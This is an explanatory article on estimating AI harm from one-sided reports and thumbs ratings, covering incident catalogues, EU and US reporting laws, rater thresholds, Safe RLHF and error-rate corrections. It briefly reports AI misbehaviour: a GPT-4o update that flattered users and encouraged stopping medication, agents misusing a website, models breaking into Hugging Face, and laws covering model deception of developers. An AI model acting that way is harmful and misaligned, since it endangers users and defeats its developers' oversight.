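# Learning from unpaired good-or-bad harm reports about deployed AI systems

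## What a harm report records

A harm report is a record that someone judged one output, decision or event of an artificial intelligence (AI) system to be harmful. For example, a patient complains that a chatbot told her to stop taking her tablets, a loan applicant tells a charity that a bank's scoring program turned him down because of his race, or a user clicks the thumbs-down button under an answer. Companies and researchers train models on these records so that the next version produces fewer outputs of the kind people marked as bad. They also use the records to try to estimate how often a system does harm once people are using it.

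Other fields have long collected reports for the second purpose. The United States government gathers accounts of illness after vaccination in the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), and NASA runs a confidential reporting system for aviation safety. Like these older reports, each AI report describes a single event without a matching event that went well, and harmful events that nobody reported are missing from the data. Learning from the reports therefore requires assumptions about the events that were not reported, and which assumptions are sensible depends on how reports come to be made.

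### From an event to an entry

In the third week of April 2025, OpenAI changed GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users began to complain online. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the new version validated conspiracy theories and encouraged users to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew that version about a week later. Suppose one of those users asked whether she could stop taking a daily heart medicine, and the chatbot told her she could.

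Whether a harm has occurred at this point depends on the definition in use. If she ignores the advice, nobody is hurt. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the definitions that databases and laws rely on. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, accepts an alleged "near harm", while the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) requires that the event lead to actual harm. A scheme that uses the OECD's wording therefore excludes the ignored advice before anyone considers reporting it.

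If she does stop the tablets and falls ill two weeks later, she still has to connect the two, and she may well blame her heart. Dai and colleagues cite an earlier study of user-led audits in which participants were unsure whether an algorithm's behaviour counted as harm when they did not know how it had treated other people. Providers run classifiers over inputs and outputs, and these can detect some events that users miss. But Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of production incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Bad advice in a fluent answer is presumably harder for a monitor to detect than a fault in a cloud service, so the figure may understate how much cases like hers depend on people noticing the harm.

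Then she has to report it, so she must know where to go and think it worth the trouble. In April 2025 many people posted on Twitter, which worked because the fault affected nearly everyone and produced funny or alarming screenshots. Dai and colleagues contrast this with Reddit threads from about the same time, which described severe mental health crises among people whom ChatGPT seemed to have led into "spiritual delusions". OpenAI made no comparable public response to those. Dai and colleagues speculate that Reddit was worse at turning separate stories into a visible pattern, but they grant that a rollback could not have fixed this problem as easily. Harms that affect few people or make dull posts are the most likely to be lost at this step. Reports can also lack detail, and without the chat transcript it may be impossible to reproduce the answer.

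Next, a company's staff or a catalogue's editors decide whether to accept the report. The staff sort real incidents from false alarms. The editors check the event against their definition and look for an existing entry it belongs to. If four hundred other users received the same advice about their medicines, the catalogue may record one incident and leave out the other four hundred. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether repeated occurrences of one failure should count once or many times.

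The last step is coding, in which a person or a program assigns the entry a summary and a set of categories. *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) shows how much information this step can lose. The OECD's catalogue takes each incident's headline and summary from whichever news source has the highest web traffic, so the record reflects one outlet's emphasis. In the AI Incident Database, Ledford searched for harms to workers with seven terms such as "hiring" and "workplace". The search returned 126 incidents, and after reading them Ledford judged 57 to be about labour. A researcher looking for dangerous medication advice would also have to search broadly and read the results, because the entry might be filed under health, misinformation or the company's name. Reasonable people also classify the same incident differently, and none of the category schemes that the AI Incident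 Database hosts covers all of its entries.

### Three kinds of data

The woman's story could enter any of three kinds of collection, which differ in what they leave visible.

| | Who files | One entry | Good judgements | Unreported cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News-based catalogue | Volunteers submit news reports, or software gathers them | One incident, with all the articles about it | Absent | Invisible |
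| Individual reports about one system | Anyone the system affects | One person's account of an experience | Absent | Invisible in the reports; the system's owner may hold usage logs |
| Reactions inside a product | The user | One click on one output | Present, as thumbs-up | Present as unrated outputs, with no sign of which did harm |

The two best-known catalogues are the AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which opened to the public in 2023. The AI Incident Database relies on public submissions, while the OECD uses a commercial service that scans the world's news and groups the articles by machine learning. Ledford found that the AI Incident Database held 3,545 news reports on 721 incidents on 1 August 2024, about five per incident. In the OECD's catalogue, 600 incidents affecting workers in the United States since January 2023 had 6,744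 articles, about eleven per incident. These ratios measure press interest, and Ledford notes that the Hollywood strikes drew heavy coverage regardless of how exposed that industry really was to harm from AI.

The catalogues also mix systems and kinds of failure. Dai and colleagues cite an entry about New Orleans police using facial recognition that the city had banned. The complaint is about what the police did and doesn't show how often the software errs. A catalogue can establish that a type of harm has happened, but its counts are a poor guide to how common that harm is.

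Dai and colleagues propose a narrower scheme, which they call aggregated individual reporting. Members of an affected population report problems with one named system, and an administrator combines the reports over time and acts when certain patterns appear. For a general chatbot, the population might include users' families as well as users. In one of their examples, a hospital collects clinicians' reports on a "scribe", a program that writes up appointments. If the reports show that the scribe tends to make mistakes about medicines that patients take on a schedule, the hospital can warn its staff and press the supplier for a fix. What an administrator can do depends heavily on who it is. The company that owns a system can check reports against its own records and withdraw a bad version, but it can also ignore what it finds. A charity or government agency can put pressure on the company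 from outside, but has almost no information beyond the reports.

Dai and colleagues argue for combining reports by comparing two American schemes. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must respond. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that has resulted from the complaints taken together, although academics have found troubling trends in the same data. Analysts of VAERS instead look for vaccines with an abnormally high frequency of some illness. After doctors began to notice myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, following COVID-19 vaccination, later analysis of VAERS reports showed that the excess cases were confined to younger men.

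The evidence for AI is thinner. Dai and colleagues know of no public scheme of this sort in mainstream use, and the faults in their leading example, the GPT-4o update, became known without one. That example is good evidence that users see faults that a company's own tests miss, but nobody has tested whether a standing scheme would catch the faults that users don't post about. Dai and colleagues concede that the reports are "one-sided", since people file when something has gone wrong, and that organised campaigns could flood a scheme with complaints.

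Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons take the least effort to use and produce the least information per record. A thumbs-down rarely shows why the user disliked the answer, which may have been false, rude, a refusal, or correct but unwelcome. A thumbs-up does not mean that no harm occurred, since the woman with the heart condition might have wanted permission to stop taking her tablets and been delighted with the answer. Unlike outsiders, the provider knows how many outputs went unrated and can search them. Anthropic, for instance, has a system called Clio that sorts chat transcripts into clusters to show how people use its Claude models.

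### The quantities involved

An exposure is one occasion on which the harm could have occurred, such as a conversation, a loan decision or a user's month with a product. For each exposure let $Y = 1$ if harm occurred, under whatever definition is in use, and $Y = 0$ if it did not. Let $R = 1$ if someone filed a harm report about it, and $R = 0$ otherwise. Two rates follow:

- the harm rate, $h = P(Y=1)$, is the share of exposures in which harm occurs;
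- the reporting rate, $q = P(R=1 \mid Y=1)$, is the share of harmful events that someone reports.

People also file reports about events that do not meet the definition. Write $f = P(R=1 \mid Y=0)$ for the rate of these false reports among harmless exposures. The share of exposures that produce a report is then

$$P(R=1) = hq + (1-h)f.$$

A collection of reports gives at best the rate of reports per exposure, and even that requires a count of exposures, which outsiders often lack. The same rate can result from very different amounts of harm. In an invented example with a million conversations and no false reports, five reports arrive if 100 conversations do harm and 5% of the harmed users report it. Five also arrive if 500 conversations do harm, five times as many, and 1% of the harmed users report it. If just one in 100,000 harmless conversations also draws a report, that adds about ten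 false reports, twice the number of true ones.

### Single labels and comparisons

A thumbs-down is an unpaired label, which is a judgement that a single output is good or bad, made without comparing it to another output for the same input. A harm report is also an unpaired label, and it always marks the output as bad. Much of the theory of training models on human judgements starts from paired preferences instead, where a person sees two outputs for the same input and says which is better. LMArena, a public website that ranks language models, collects these preferences from its visitors.

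The standard account of paired preferences is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each output $a$ for an input $x$ a reward $r(x,a)$, a number that stands for how good the output is, and sets the probability that a person prefers $a$ to $b$ at

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,a)}}{e^{r(x,a)} + e^{r(x,b)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,a) - r(x,b))}}.$$

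When a person compares two outputs, the probability that they pick the better one depends only on the difference between the two rewards. It is about 0.73 whether the rewards are 2 and 1 or 12 and 11. Anything that raises or lowers both rewards equally, such as a hard question or a rater in a bad mood, cancels out. An unpaired label has no second reward to subtract, so these effects don't cancel. A thumbs-down could mean that the answer was worse than the chatbot's usual answers, or that this user gives everything a thumbs-down.

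### Who has to report

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) write in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that government reporting schemes typically require businesses to report but make reporting voluntary for the public. The reporting rules in AI laws enacted by December 2026 follow this pattern and cover only severe events.

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in essence the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine these providers since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death, serious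 harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

Reporting practice is still unsettled. The European Commission confirmed in September 2026 that OpenAI had sent it an incident report after AI agents used a German website as a message board. Investigators had counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents there, according to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026). The Commission had received no formal report of another incident, known as RubyGems, and Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* adds that the EU AI Act is not entirely clear about how severe an event must be. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act did cover the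 July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but may not cover future incidents.

Article 73 of the same Act covers incident reporting for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. Sidhu and colleagues give the reporting deadlines as two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious incidents. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the starting date as 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, has since postponed the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 73 is outside the postponed sections, so the reporting duty may formally have begun. But those sections include the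 rules that decide which systems are high-risk, and until they apply, the duty applies to hardly anyone. Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, providers of high-risk systems that the AI Office supervises will report to that office directly.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include theft of or tampering with a model's weights that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and certain kinds of deception by a model against its developer. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition but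 takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

On a plain reading, a patient's death after a chatbot told her to stop taking her heart medicine could be a serious incident under Article 55, but it fits none of California's four categories. None of these laws requires anyone to record the chatbot's advice if she ignored it.

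## Why isolated good and bad labels need a baseline

A thumbs-down depends on how good the answer was and also on how good an answer the user required. A simple model separates the two. Let $r$ be the quality of an output and let $\tau$ (tau) be the rater's threshold, the quality at which she is as likely to call the output good as bad. The chance of a good label is then

$$P(\text{good}) = \sigma(r - \tau) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r - \tau)}}.$$

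This is the curve from the Bradley–Terry model, with the rater's threshold in place of the second output. Someone who asks a chatbot for a limerick may have a low threshold, and someone who asks whether to stop taking a heart medicine probably has a high one.

### When the threshold cancels

Suppose raters label two outputs, $a$ and $b$, for the same prompt $x$, and apply the same threshold to both. It helps to work in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of a good label divided by the chance of a bad one, because in this model the log-odds are simply $r - \tau$. Subtracting one output's log-odds from the other's gives

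$$[r(x,a) - \tau] - [r(x,b) - \tau] = r(x,a) - r(x,b).$$

If two outputs have qualities 2 and 1 and the threshold is 3, they get good labels 27% and 12% of the time. If the threshold is 0, the rates are 88% and 73%. The difference in log-odds is 1 in both cases, so we can learn which output is better and by how much without knowing the threshold.

In the logs of a deployed assistant, a prompt typically appears once, with one output. Comparing labels then means comparing across prompts, so the difference in log-odds includes the difference between two thresholds. Suppose one output has quality 2 and its rater has a threshold of 3, while another has quality 1 and its rater has a threshold of 0. The first gets a good label with probability $\sigma(-1)$, or 27%, and the second with probability $\sigma(1)$, or 73%. The better output is less likely to get a good label, and collecting more labels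 under the same conditions only makes the wrong ranking look more certain. In general, adding any amount $c(x)$ to both the quality and the threshold at each prompt leaves the probability of every label unchanged.

Differing thresholds do less damage when they are spread evenly across outputs. If half the raters of each output have a threshold of 3 and the other half 0, the better output gets 57% good labels and the worse one 43%. The order is right, although the gap in log-odds shrinks from 1 to 0.6. The order reverses when demanding raters are concentrated on particular outputs. A company could cause this by accident if it sent medical questions to its strongest model and small talk to a cheaper one, since the strongest model would then answer the most worried users. Training on unpaired labels therefore needs either a baseline for each prompt or a good reason to believe thresholds are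 unrelated to which output people saw. KTO, a training method for unpaired labels, calculates a baseline from how far the model has moved from its starting copy.

### What pairs recover and what they lose

Most theory of paired preferences assumes that every output has a true reward and asks how fast training finds it. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the data instead. Each record contains a prompt, a winning output and a losing output. The records determine how likely raters are to prefer one output to another, for each pair that occurs in the data. A single reward per output can reproduce all of those probabilities if, for a given prompt, the winner and the loser come independently from two distributions, $p_+$ and $p_-$. The reward is then

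$$r(x,a) = \log \frac{p_+(a \mid x)}{p_-(a \mid x)}.$$

An output that appears four times as often among the winners as among the losers has a reward of $\log 4$, about 1.4. An output that wins and loses equally often has a reward of zero, whether or not it is harmful.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, notes that comparisons supervise only differences between rewards, so moving the zero would also make no difference that the data can reveal. Suppose the woman with the heart condition could get one of two answers, one telling her to stop her tablets today and the other telling her to stop them over a week without seeing a doctor. If 73% of raters prefer the second answer, its reward is higher by 1. Two sound answers, one slightly clearer than the other, could produce the same 73%. Pairs therefore cannot show whether both outputs for a prompt are harmful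 or both are fine, but an absolute label on each output can. For this reason, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, advises interpreting a reward model only through the rankings it produces, unless one fixes a zero by convention.

Pairs also cover only the kinds of comparison that people collected. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions. The models trained on two datasets that emphasise safety ranked 74.0% and 74.8% of the test pairs correctly, against 82.2% for the model trained on UltraFeedback's own pairs. Another reward model supplied the test labels, so the scores measure agreement with that model, not with people. Still, the gap suggests that learning which of two dangerous answers is worse does not transfer fully to ordinary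 requests.

The cancellation depends on the raters' preferences fitting a single scale. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of rewards can reproduce their choices, and training settles on the closest set that the Bradley–Terry model allows. In a synthetic test with 131,072 comparisons, Pukdee and colleagues found that predicted preference probabilities were off by about 2.8 percentage points on average when the model held, and by 6.6 when it did not. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) found cycles larger than sampling noise in votes from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena). Xing also shows that comparisons alone cannot generally separate how good outputs are from how closely raters looked at them. Pairing therefore removes a threshold that raters share, but it does not correct for harm that they all tend to miss. If two answers split the vote, they may be equally good,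 or one may contain a wrong dose that most raters overlooked.

### Fixing the zero with absolute labels

*A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes comparisons as easy to collect but low in information, and judgements of a single output as more informative but harder to collect. Thumbs buttons are an exception because users click them without being paid, but the company can't control the standard those users apply. A company that hires raters can set the standard and ask for both comparisons and single-output judgements.

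Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, did so. Their annotators first labelled each answer harmful or harmless against a list of 14 categories of harm, so both answers in a pair could get the same label. The annotators then ranked the answers for harmlessness and, separately, for helpfulness. From the safety judgements the researchers trained a "cost model" that gives each answer a number $C(x,a)$, higher for more harmful answers. Training pushes the more harmful answer of each pair above the other. It also pushes answers labelled harmful above zero and answers labelled harmless below it. Dai, Pan and colleagues treat this second part as a comparison with an imaginary answer that lies exactly on the border between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero:

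$$P(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(C(x,a) - 0).$$

This is the threshold model with the sign reversed and the threshold set to zero for every prompt and annotator. The written list of 14 categories makes a common threshold plausible, but users who click thumbs-down have no such list.

The fixed zero matters because the method makes the chatbot as helpful as possible while holding its average cost below a limit. If costs could shift freely from prompt to prompt, the limit would be meaningless. After three rounds of training, the share of answers to test prompts that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The rounds also added new prompts from researchers trying to provoke bad answers, so the fall does not show how much the absolute labels alone contributed. In a narrower test of the labels, the researchers replaced the cost model with a plain safety classifier, and harmlessness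 improved much less. This suggests that the rankings contained information the labels lacked.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that ranking two harmless answers forces one to have a higher cost. It gives examples in which the earlier cost model scored harmless answers as unsafe, and attributes these errors to words such as "lock picking". It also argues that the rankings outweigh the labels, because $k$ answers to one prompt produce $k(k-1)/2$ pairs but only $k$ labels, so six answers produce 15 pairs and six labels. However, the training formula of Dai, Pan and colleagues includes both labels with every pair and so uses each of the six labels five times, which weakens this argument. The objection about harmless pairs still holds, because ranking them changes their costs without providing any information about where harm begins.

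### Counting harm from reports

Estimating how often a system does harm runs into the same difficulty. The share of exposures that produce a report is $hq + (1-h)f$, where $h$ is the harm rate, $q$ the reporting rate and $f$ the rate of false reports among harmless exposures. Someone who knows the number of reports and the number of exposures has one equation with three unknowns. Three very different situations can produce 100 reports per million uses:

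| Harm rate $h$ | Reporting rate $q$ | False-report rate $f$ | Harmful events per million uses | Reports per million uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 0 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1% | 1% | 0 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 0 | No harm to report | 0.01% | 0 | 100 |

More data doesn't help, because after ten million uses each system has about 1,000 reports. Week-to-week variation in the counts doesn't help either. *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* (2024) explains why, crediting Moreno and Girón (1998). Suppose the true number of events follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, with mean $\lambda$, and people report each event with probability $p$. The reported counts then follow a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda p$, so any two situations with the same $\lambda p$ give the same distribution of reported counts.

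Knowing more about the people who report isn't enough to separate harm from willingness to report. If older users file twice as many reports per conversation, they may suffer twice as much harm, or they may complain twice as readily. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) explains that its model needs outside information, such as some counts known to be complete, to distinguish a characteristic's effect on events from its effect on reporting. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, prove a similar result for residents' reports of problems such as fallen trees, then overcome the limitation by using repeated reports of the same incident.

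A count of reports sets a minimum for the number of harmful events only after someone has checked the reports, because some may be false. In the last row of the table, false reports account for the entire count. Even a checked count can still miss most harmful events. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the route into a public database as a funnel with six filters, from detecting the harm to fitting the database's scope. If each filter let through half of what reached it, 1.6% of harmful events would arrive. In the framework's example of an event that never arrives, a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalises people from certain postcodes, and the lender replaces the model before anyone identifies the pattern.

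Comparing two counts can work better than interpreting one. If false reports are negligible and two versions of a system have the same reporting rate $q$, then $q$ cancels in the ratio $h_1q/h_2q$, just as a shared threshold cancels when two outputs are compared. Twice as many reports per use then means twice as much harm per use. But reporting rates can differ a lot between populations. Liu and colleagues found that New Yorkers reported street tree problems in downtown Manhattan at about three times the rate in Queens, after allowing for the type of incident. Reporting rates for two AI products with different kinds of users might differ as much.

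Comparisons between groups also need a baseline. If women make up 60% of the applicants to a lending program, it is unremarkable for them to file 60% of the complaints. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) therefore assumes that whoever runs a reporting scheme knows the make-up of the population the system affects, and can compare each group's share of the reports with its share of that population.

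### Feedback that follows the system's behaviour

The threshold may depend on the system's recent behaviour as well as on the rater and the prompt. If so, the baseline moves as the system changes. Researchers have studied this in reinforcement learning, where a program learns which actions to take from the rewards it receives. Sometimes a person provides those rewards by praising or scolding the program.

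TAMER, a method that Knox and Stone developed, treats a person's feedback as a score for taking a given action in a given situation, regardless of how the learner usually behaves. The threshold stays where it is as the learner improves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, argue that people judge an action against what the learner currently does. Their method, COACH, treats feedback as an estimate of the "advantage",

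$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s).$$

Here $\pi$ is the learner's policy, its current way of choosing actions. $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected future reward if the learner takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then follows $\pi$, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected future reward if it follows $\pi$ from the start. Feedback is $Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$, so $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the threshold an action must exceed to get positive feedback. Suppose a good action is worth 1 and a bad one 0. When the learner picks the good action 20% of the time, $V^{\pi}$ is 0.2 and the good action gets feedback of +0.8. Once it picks the good action 90% of the time, the good action gets only +0.1 and the bad action gets −0.9. Because the threshold rises as the learner improves, a mediocre action can get positive feedback early in training and negative feedback later.

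MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people behave like this by asking online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. Participants learned at the start that their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and for two rounds it behaved accordingly. In the third round, every dog took the same safe but indirect route. Participants rated each step on a slider from −50 to 50. The average rating for the first step of that round was +9.8 when the dog had previously been bad, −18.3 when it had been alright and −10.8 when it had been good.

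People therefore praised or criticized the same step depending on what came before it. But their ratings fit the advantage formula only loosely. Under the formula, a dog that stays alright should be rated near zero, because it has neither improved nor got worse, and a good dog that has slipped should be rated lower. On average, people instead gave the lower rating to the dog that stayed alright, although the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people don't judge against a fixed threshold, but only weak evidence that their threshold moves in the way the formula describes.

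A learner that assumes the wrong kind of feedback can get worse when people praise it. In *Interactive Learning*, MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train a small robot to stay still when it saw a ball, giving many quick rewards, and to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but it drove forward after the trainer gave it a single reward. TAMER had treated that reward as a new, lower estimate of the value of staying still, whereas COACH makes any rewarded action more likely. One of the authors was the trainer and built this case to show the fault, so it doesn't indicate how often the fault occurs. A later paper, *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), found that TAMER struggled with advantage feedback in a simulated grid, but acknowledges other experiments in which TAMER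 did well.

The dog's trainers watched every step it took, but a chatbot's user sees only a tiny part of the chatbot's behaviour and may judge an answer against last month's version or a competitor's product. Whatever the comparison, a developer would need to correct for it before treating thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as fixed scores.

### Why complaints may not fall when a system improves

If users' thresholds rise as fast as the system's quality, the share of good labels stays the same. For example, quality 2 with a threshold of 1 gives 73% good labels, and so does quality 4 with a threshold of 3. Thresholds might rise because users have grown used to better answers. Users might also begin to trust the system with harder or riskier questions, in which case quality on those questions may not have risen.

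A related effect appears when people see fewer bad cases, even if they have no reason to expect better. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed participants 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, they made blue dots rarer for some participants, who began to call dots blue that they would previously have called purple. Neither warning participants nor paying them to be consistent removed the effect. When blue dots became more common instead, participants became stricter about what counted as blue. In another study, participants judging scientific research proposals rejected more of the ambiguous ones after clearly unethical proposals became rare.

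If users of an AI system react similarly, they will begin to report milder events as serious ones become rarer. Suppose a company cuts its harm rate from 1% to 0.5% of uses, and users still report 1% of harms. True reports fall from 100 per million uses to 50. If one in 20,000 harmless uses now draws a complaint, where none did before, that adds about 50 reports and brings the total back to about 100.

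The laboratory evidence is mixed. In visual search tasks, people usually miss more targets when targets are rare, because they become less willing to call an ambiguous item a target. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) contrast this long-established effect with the result with the dots. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of spotting cancerous cells, reports that the direction can depend on whether observers learn after each answer if they were right. A study closer to everyday judgements of harm, *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, found that people widened the concept as clear cases became rarer, but the effects were small. Rarity can evidently move a threshold, but it is much less certain whether it moves users' thresholds up or down, and whether it moves them far enough to hide a real improvement.

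A developer can check whether hired raters' threshold for a good label has moved by mixing old outputs in with new ones. If this year's raters label last year's outputs bad more often than last year's raters did, and the outputs have not gone out of date, the threshold has risen. Developers can't run an equivalent check on harm reports, because people report what has just happened to them and nobody can recreate last year's events for this year's users.

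## Whether the same event gets the same label

The woman with the heart condition complained about the chatbot's advice. Anyone who trains a model on her complaint, or counts it, assumes that a second person reading the advice would have labelled it as she did, and that both would give it the same label next year. This assumption of labelling consistency can fail in several ways.

People can agree about which outputs are worse and still disagree about which are bad. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of how language models treat disability, four annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts. Their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4, but they ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.99. In the threshold model's terms, they shared a scale but had different thresholds. A researcher can correct for this by comparing each rating with that annotator's usual rating,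 but someone who files a single harm report has no usual rating to compare it with.

A person's threshold can also drift, as it did for the participants who began to call purple dots blue. Comparing two raters doesn't reveal drift if both drift together. Organisations change their standards too. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, write that the database's editors have spent years developing their guidelines in response to new technologies and new harms. The editors might therefore accept an event today that they rejected early on.

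The same event can get a different label when the definition changes. According to Sidhu and colleagues, an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act tied safety incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or to a billion dollars in damage. Under that version, a theft of model weights that led to one death would have counted only if it had the required connection to harm on that scale. The final version covers such a theft directly.

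Even a fixed definition leaves room for disagreement. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) objects to an entry in AIAAIC, another public catalogue, about smog from gas turbines at an xAI data centre, because no AI application caused the smog. It also questions whether a lawsuit over copying text to train AI models fits the OECD's definition. But a careful reader could include both cases under that definition, because it covers the development of AI systems as well as their use, includes indirect harm, and lists environmental damage and breaches of intellectual property law.

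A thumbs-down is also ambiguous, because users can click it when an answer is false, rude, dangerous or a refusal. If a company makes its chatbot refuse dangerous requests more often, thumbs-down clicks may rise while harm falls. A training method such as KTO may then receive contradictory labels for similar answers.

### Correcting a count for labelling errors

Once a company has settled on one definition of harm, it can treat departures from that definition as errors. The standard model has two error rates. A rater's sensitivity, $Se$, is the chance that she flags a harmful event, and her specificity, $Sp$, is the chance that she leaves a harmless event unflagged. If a share $h$ of events is harmful, the share she flags is

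$$p = h \cdot Se + (1-h)(1-Sp).$$

This is the earlier equation for reports, with sensitivity in place of the reporting rate and $1-Sp$ in place of the false-report rate. Solving it for $h$ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

$$h = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}.$$

Suppose raters read a random sample of conversations and flag 1.5% of them. If their sensitivity is 80% and their specificity is 99%, the corrected harm rate is $0.005/0.79$, or 0.63%. If their specificity is 98.5%, the corrected rate is zero, because false flags alone would account for all 1.5%. If it is 98%, the corrected rate is negative, so at least one of the inputs is wrong or the sample was unusual by chance.

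The estimate depends far more on specificity than on sensitivity:

| Specificity | Harm rate if sensitivity is 60% | If 80% | If 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 0.85% | 0.63% | 0.51% |
| 99.5% | 1.68% | 1.26% | 1.01% |
| 100% | 2.50% | 1.88% | 1.50% |

Two-thirds of the flags are wrong, even though the raters judge 99% of harmless conversations correctly, because harmless conversations vastly outnumber harmful ones. At a harm rate of 0.63%, 100,000 conversations include about 633 harmful ones, of which the raters flag 506. They also flag 1% of the 99,367 harmless ones, which adds 994 false flags.

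Measuring specificity precisely enough is therefore hard. If a company tests its raters on 1,000 conversations that it knows to be harmless and they flag ten, the observed specificity is 99%. But the true rate of false flags could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.8%. With a sensitivity of 80%, the corrected harm rate could be anything from zero to about 1.3%.

How researchers choose a test sample also matters. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts for accounts of AI harm and related fears. The model flagged about 575,000. Two researchers then checked 50 flagged posts and 50 unflagged ones. In this sample, 70% of the flags were correct, and the model had caught 97% of the harm posts. These figures fit 35 correct flags and one missed post.

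The model's sensitivity on the full Reddit collection is probably lower than the 97% found in the sample, because flagged posts made up half the sample but only a tenth of the collection. One missed post among the 50 unflagged posts sampled implies about 100,000 among the 5.1 million unflagged posts in the collection, compared with about 400,000 correct flags, which puts the sensitivity near 80%. This estimate depends on a single missed post, so the real figure could be as low as about 40% or close to 100%. The same arithmetic suggests that the model flagged only about 3% of the posts that did not describe harm, but those posts made up 30% of its flags. Rowe and colleagues accepted these false flags to miss fewer real accounts, and relied on a later step to remove them.

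### What repeated labels add

The Rogan–Gladen correction requires knowing the raters' error rates. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate those rates without knowing which events are truly harmful, provided that several raters label the same events. The method starts with a guess for each event, such as the majority label. It compares each rater's labels with these guesses to estimate the rater's sensitivity and specificity. It then recalculates the probability that each event is harmful, giving more weight to raters who appear more accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

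Overlapping labels make it possible to estimate the harm rate and the raters' error rates because they provide more numbers than a single count. Three raters who each label every event as harmful or harmless can produce eight patterns of labels. The frequencies of those patterns must add up to 100%, which leaves seven independent numbers for seven unknowns, namely the harm rate and two error rates for each rater. Two raters provide only three numbers for five unknowns, and one rater provides one number for three unknowns.

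Having several raters label the same event also helps show which flags to believe. Suppose 1% of events are harmful, and each rater flags 80% of harmful events and 1% of harmless ones. If only one rater sees an event and flags it, the event has a 45% chance of being harmful. If three raters see it and two flag it, the chance is 93%. If only one of the three flags it, the chance is 3%.

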